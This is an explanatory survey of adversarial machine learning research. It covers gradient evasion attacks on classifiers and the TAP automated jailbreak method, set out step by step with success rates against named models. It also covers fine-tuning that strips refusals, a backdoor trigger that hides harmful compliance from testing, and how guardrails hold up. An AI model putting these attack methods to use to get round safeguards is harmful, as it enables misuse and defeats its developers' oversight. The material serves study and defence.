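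A classifier that retrains on the attacker's queries might learn to block him. But if it learns to flag everything he sends, including harmless probes, it will start flagging legitimate items too, and he will have carried out an availability attack. Another open question was whether randomised answers make evasion harder. The query-strategies paper had noted that the attacker's queries all spread out from the item he really wants to send, so a defender who looks at them can guess his intention.

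Two of the questions anticipated the group's next attack. One was whether an attacker could exploit the structure of an SVM with a curved boundary, which is generally not convex-inducing. The other was what the attacker could learn by training his own classifier on similar data and studying it offline.

### Following the slope of the score

Early in 2013, many researchers thought that curved boundaries might resist evasion. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had built a detector of malicious PDF files, and against an SVM with a curved boundary their most aggressive evasion worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected that the SVM's transformation of the features was too hard to invert. Biggio recalls in *Wild Patterns*, his 2018 survey with Fabio Roli, that this result prompted him and his colleagues to try an attack designed for such classifiers. An attacker doesn't need to invert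 the transformation if he can compute the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest.

Nelson, Šrndić and Laskov were among the eight authors of the resulting paper. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, also changed the attacker's goal. An item that barely crosses the boundary is easy to stop, because the defender can move the threshold slightly. Their attacker therefore fixes a budget d_max and looks for the item within it that the classifier accepts most confidently. If g(x) is the score, with high values for malicious items, he solves

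minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where x⁰ is the original item and d measures the size of the change. He takes a small step in the direction that lowers g fastest, returns to the edge of the budget if he has overshot it, and repeats until the score stops improving.

This can go wrong in places where the classifier had little or no training data. The score there may be flat, which leaves the attacker without a direction, or simply arbitrary. The group therefore added a second term:

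minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n known legitimate items xᵢ. The function k is large when x is close to xᵢ, h sets what distance counts as close, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. The term pulls the altered item towards regions with many legitimate items, but this makes the route less direct and may require more changes.

An attacker who cannot see g trains a surrogate. He collects a small dataset from a similar source, labels it by querying the target if he can, and trains a classifier of the same type on it. He then runs the attack on the surrogate and sends the result to the real system.

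The group first tried the attack on an SVM trained on 100 images to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. They altered an image of a 3, allowing a total change of 5,000 grey levels, about 2.5% of the range across the image's 784 pixels. Without the second term, the attack produced an image that the SVM classified as a 7 although it hardly looked like one. Adding the term made the image a visible mixture of the two digits.

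The PDF test was closer to a real application. The group used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, half of them for training, and represented each file by its counts of about 100 structural keywords. The attacker could only add keywords, since removing them might break the file. The group set every classifier to flag 0.5% of harmless files.

- **Linear SVM:** 5 to 10 added keywords were almost always enough. The gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most useful weight until it reached the maximum, then moved to the next.
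- **SVM with a curved boundary:** it held out longer than the linear one but also failed as the number of additions grew. For some settings the second term made the attack much more successful.
- **Neural network:** it seemed robust at first, because its score was so flat in places that the attack stopped after a few steps. The second term gave the attack a direction and removed much of this protection.

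Without the second term, an attacker with a surrogate trained on only 100 files did almost as well as one who knew the target detector exactly. This was the paper's most worrying result, but the attacker knew which features the detector used and which algorithm had trained it, and his 100 files came from the same collection as the detector's training data.

Biggio and colleagues suggested training classifiers to enclose the legitimate items more tightly, so that an attacker would have to imitate those items closely. They also suggested adding attack samples to the training data. They expected either defence to increase false alarms and did not test them. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack to show that PDF detectors with curved boundaries were vulnerable after all.

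### Adversarial examples and the question of priority

A few months after the evasion paper, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that deep networks for recognising objects misclassify images after alterations almost too small to see. Research on these altered images, which became known as adversarial examples, attracted far more attention than the earlier work on spam and malware.

The two groups had started from different problems. According to Biggio, Szegedy's group wanted to understand what a network had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected to see obvious changes to the object or its background. Their problem is closer to Lowd and Meek's than to that of the 2013 evasion paper, which limited the size of the change and looked for the most confident error within that limit. Seeking a confident error often makes more sense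 for an attacker than seeking the smallest change, because nobody inspects a malicious PDF for changes in its keyword counts.

Biggio and Roli rightly objected to papers that date the whole field from 2014, although they have a stake in the question. Lowd and Meek's reworded emails were already adversarial examples in 2005, though they weren't called that.

The survey credits the 2013 paper with the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits against nonlinear classifiers, but the paper's digit test used a linear SVM, and it tested nonlinear classifiers only on PDF files. The paper credits a 2002 technique of Polina Golland's as the inspiration for its gradient method. Its neural networks had a single hidden layer and about 100 inputs, so it did not show that invisible changes can fool a deep network, which was discovered later. It does have a good claim to being an early demonstration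 that attacks built on a surrogate model also work against the real target.

### Measuring security as the attacker gets stronger

A standard accuracy test would have revealed none of these weaknesses, because it uses inputs that nobody has altered. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014), a book chapter that Nelson also co-authored, sets out a more demanding procedure. The tester specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change, works out the best attack under those assumptions, and then runs it at increasing strength. For the PDF detector, strength is the number of keywords the attacker may add, from 0 to 50. For a poisoning attack, it could be the number of poisoned training points.

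The result is a curve of accuracy against attack strength instead of a single figure. The point at zero strength is the ordinary accuracy test. The classifier that does best there may fail after a few changes, while a slightly less accurate one may decline slowly and be the better choice for a system under attack. As in 2006, the group assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, but this time they assumed he also knows the features.

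Such a curve can overstate a classifier's security if the attack used to produce it is weak. The neural network in the PDF test looked secure until the group added the second term to its attack. The same mistake recurred with deep networks. Biggio cites a defence called distillation, which failed against attacks built on surrogate models.

Biggio and his colleagues also ran this kind of test on the vision system of a humanoid robot, which had to recognise 28 household objects. One version rejected any image whose internal representation was too far from the training examples. This worked against small changes, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on unaltered images. It failed against larger changes because the network's internal representation of an altered image of a detergent bottle became indistinguishable from that of a cup, even though the image still looked nothing like a cup.

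## Language models: automated jailbreaks, fine-tuning and Nelson's views on security

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Under the 2006 classification it would count as an exploratory attack, because it does not interfere with training. Nelson began working on jailbreaks at Robust Intelligence, where he helped automate the search for them. He then tested whether a model still refuses such requests after it has been fine-tuned for a specialised field.

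### Jailbreaking as a search

In 2023 most ways of jailbreaking a model took a lot of human effort or required access to its weights, the numbers set during training. Many automated methods produced strings of nonsense, which a filter can spot. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), which Nelson wrote with six others, presented an automated method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) that needs only black-box access and writes its prompts in ordinary language. The group considered such attacks more worrying than manual ones, since people who know nothing about language models can run them, and keeping a model's details secret does not prevent them.

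TAP uses two language models besides the target. The attacker model writes prompts and the evaluator model judges them. The search starts from a harmful request, and each round has four steps:

1. The attacker writes several variations of each prompt still in play, taking earlier failures into account.
2. The evaluator discards variations that no longer ask for the same thing.
3. TAP sends the rest to the target, and the evaluator scores the answers. A top score ends the search.
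4. If there is no top score, TAP keeps the best-scoring prompts for the next round.

The second step serves the same purpose as the limit on changes in the work on evasion. The attacker may reword the request freely but may not change what is being requested.

An earlier method, PAIR, also has one model refine prompts for another, but it follows a single line of refinements and discards nothing. Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two on 50 harmful requests, with these success rates:

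| Target | TAP (GPT-4 as judge) | PAIR (GPT-4 as judge) | TAP (human judges) | PAIR (human judges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 60% | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 44% | 76% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 78% | 88% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 24% | 42% | 22% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

All these models are now several generations old. Against GPT-4, TAP used an average of about 29 queries per request and PAIR nearly 40. Lowd and Meek's spammer needed thousands, but he tested words one at a time, whereas TAP's attacker model can reword the whole request at each attempt.

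The 4% for Llama-2-7B measures only its resistance to TAP, not its general security. GCG, an attack that uses the model's weights, succeeded on 54% of the requests, though with about 256,000 queries per request. Some of TAP's jailbreaks also worked on other models. Of 42 it found on GPT-4 Turbo, 24 worked on GPT-4 and 6 on Claude 3 Opus, but none worked on Llama-2-7B.

The group tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. When the attacker wrote only one variation per round, success fell from 84% to 48%, even though the group repeated the search until it had used more queries than full TAP. When the evaluator stopped discarding off-topic prompts, success fell to 72% and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. The off-topic prompts used up queries and could take the place of better ones, because TAP carries only a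 limited number of prompts into the next round.

#### Who decides that a jailbreak worked

In the first two columns of the table, GPT-4 both guided the search and decided whether it had succeeded. This can inflate the result, because the search ends and counts as a success as soon as GPT-4 gives an answer the top score, even if the answer doesn't deserve it.

The last two columns show the human check from the paper's appendix. The authors graded the answers themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. In their grading, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 dropped by 16 points and PAIR's did not change, so TAP's lead shrank from 15 requests to 7 out of 50. A lead that small on one model could be chance, but TAP was ahead on all nine models in the human check, so it is probably the better method, though by a smaller margin than in the headline figures. GPT-4 could also be too strict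 as a grader. On GPT-4 Turbo, it credited PAIR with fewer jailbreaks than the human graders did.

TAP depends heavily on a good evaluator. When the group used the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the evaluator, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%, because the evaluator misclassified failures as jailbreaks and ended the search too early.

### What fine-tuning does to refusals

Llama-2-7B's resistance to attacks of this kind made it a good starting point for Nelson's next study. *Fine-Tuning LLMs Breaks Their Safety and Security Alignment*, a May 2024 article on Cisco's website, compared the model with three versions that Microsoft researchers had specialised for biomedicine, finance and law. "Alignment" here means training a model to refuse harmful requests.

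Nelson's team gave each model 250 jailbreak queries and scored every answer from 0 to 4 for understanding, compliance and harmfulness. The original model scored above 1 for harmfulness on 1.6% of its answers, compared with 26.4%, 26.8% and 27.6% for the specialised versions. The original also scored slightly higher for understanding, so a failure to understand the queries does not explain its safer answers.

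The article opens with the claim that the specialised models were "over 22 times more likely" to produce a harmful response. A later passage shows that this figure is a ratio of odds. The original model gave 4 harmful answers and 246 others, which is odds of about 0.016. The biomedical model gave 66 and 184, which is odds of about 0.36, or 22 times as high. The rate of harmful answers was about 17 times as high, but even that ratio is unreliable because it depends on only 4 harmful answers from the original model. With 6, it would have been about 11. The absolute increase of about 25 percentage points is a better summary.

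Nelson said that his team did not fully understand the cause, but he offered a hypothesis. A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) after another, and each possible answer is a path through these choices. In his view, alignment makes the paths to harmful answers unlikely but does not remove them. Fine-tuning then changes the model's weights to favour new knowledge, and nothing guarantees that the harmful paths will stay unlikely.

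The formula for fine-tuning shows why there is no guarantee. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as

minimise over Δθ:  Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ is the original weights and Δθ is the change to them. Each aᵢ is the desired answer to a user's message uᵢ under standing instructions sᵢ. The sum covers only the examples in the new dataset, so if none of them contains a refusal, the formula does not penalize a change that makes the model stop refusing.

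Qi and colleagues had found the effect seven months before Nelson's article. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B's chat version on three commonly used harmless datasets, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from under 1% to between 12% and 19%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's share rose from about 5% to between 24% and 32%. Deliberate attacks did far more damage. Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 89%. The group concluded that safety training had made only "relatively surface-level changes", which fits Nelson's hypothesis. Nelson's study extends their finding to a different kind of test, since his team used jailbreak queries and human graders, while Qi's group used plain harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers.

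Mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data only partly helps. Adding 500 safety examples to one of the harmless datasets lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 32% to 20%, still well above the 5.5% before fine-tuning.

Such percentages can vary by chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two harmless datasets, five times each, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. Every combination of model and dataset produced a substantially more harmful model. But in the most extreme case, the resulting model complied with either 73% or 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. Repeating the same test on the same model could also change the score. Noise of that size could not plausibly explain the 25-point rise in Nelson's study, but it makes the differences of about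 a point between his three specialised models uninformative.

Fraser and colleagues also trained one model on its own answers to the questions in each dataset, which did much less harm than training it on the human-written answers. The damage therefore seems to come mostly from new content or a new writing style, rather than from changing the weights in itself.

### Nelson's advice and his employers' business

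Nelson had complained about poorly understood models well before he studied jailbreaks. In his 2021 interview with Robust Intelligence, he said there was "a lot of alchemy" in machine learning. He meant that the methods of learning are scientific, but often nobody fully understands how well the resulting model suits its purpose. A model may score better than its previous version without anyone knowing what it has learned or where it is vulnerable. He also said that people rely on machine learning "as a type of magic often without considering its limitations".

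The 2024 article therefore recommends that companies test their models continuously, during development and after release, as they already test ordinary software. It also recommends that they protect each model with a separate safety and security layer that fine-tuning cannot affect.

There is a strong case for repeated testing because a harmless-looking update can undo a model's refusals without affecting its usefulness. But testing can miss problems, as Qi and colleagues showed by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they included a secret trigger. The fine-tuned model answered 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger, not far above the original model's 1.8%, and 63.3% of those with it. A company that did not know the trigger could have tested the model repeatedly and found little wrong.

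Both of Nelson's recommendations describe things his employers sell. Robust Intelligence had developed a firewall for AI before Cisco bought the company in 2024, according to UC San Diego's *A Look at AI and Security with a Data Scientist*. According to the Cisco staff page of a former Robust Intelligence engineer, the detection system in AI Defense, Cisco's current product, is built on that firewall. Nelson's article ends by recommending AI Defense and inviting readers to book a demonstration. The advice may still be right, and Qi and colleagues had published similar findings on fine-tuning from outside the company. But Nelson's commercial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence that the products work, which the article does not supply.

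Nelson's advice is for companies that deploy models. The interview, the article and his Cisco biography do not discuss catastrophic risk or government regulation of AI, and he has made no known statement on either subject.

### How much a separate layer protects

The TAP paper had already tested a separate layer, Llama Guard. This small language model from Meta reads each prompt together with the target's answer and classifies the pair as safe or unsafe. If the pair was unsafe, the user received a refusal instead of the answer. TAP still succeeded on 84% of requests when Llama Guard protected GPT-4, compared with 90% without it. On GPT-4o the success rate hardly changed, but the average number of queries tripled to 50. The guardrail was more effective against PAIR, the weaker attack, and cut its success rate on GPT-4 from 60% to 39%. GPT-4 was again the judge, so the exact figures should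 be treated with the same caution as before.

Llama Guard looks much better against people who ask for something harmful directly. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) described a cybersecurity assistant that Nelson helped to build at Cisco. On its own, the assistant refused or responded safely to 92% of 400 harmful requests. Adding Llama Guard raised this to 99%, reducing failures from about 32 to about 4. The test did not measure resistance to jailbreaks, which the assistant had not been trained for. The researchers strongly recommended that anyone deploying it add further safeguards.

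The advantage of a separate guardrail is that a company can fine-tune the model as often as it likes without changing the guardrail's weights, though the guardrail will not stop every attack. If fine-tuning makes a model comply with a quarter of jailbreak queries instead of almost none, the guardrail can still catch some of the harmful answers. This helps only if the people running the model want the protection. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and anyone who downloads them can leave the guardrail out.

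### Jailbreak resistance in 2025 and 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute had found them in every system it had tested. But jailbreaks were getting harder to find in some models. Experts took 40 times as long to find jailbreaks for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier.

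OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in its own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques and says the improvement also holds over longer interactions. At that rate, a patient attacker could still get some requests through if the model were the only defence. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers to detect misuse, and it reviews activity afterwards. Some of these classifiers read the model's internal activity, so they depend more on its weights than the layer Nelson recommended does.

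The research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions, measuring what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reported the results in July 2026 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300, whereas the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's tests. The two sets of tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the layers around the model provided much of the protection.

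Progress has also been uneven across developers. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that attackers with little skill got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards 98–100% of the time.

Strong safeguards block some legitimate work, much as a strict spam filter blocks some real mail. Anthropic runs separate classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5, in addition to safety training, access controls and monitoring. It set the cybersecurity classifiers to block some harmless requests because a wider margin catches more dangerous ones. OpenAI likewise expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security work.

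Developers and outside researchers do not always agree on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced he had jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores higher the more it adds to what an attacker could already do, the more tasks it works on, and the easier it is to find and use. In a later report on Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the scale's top level.
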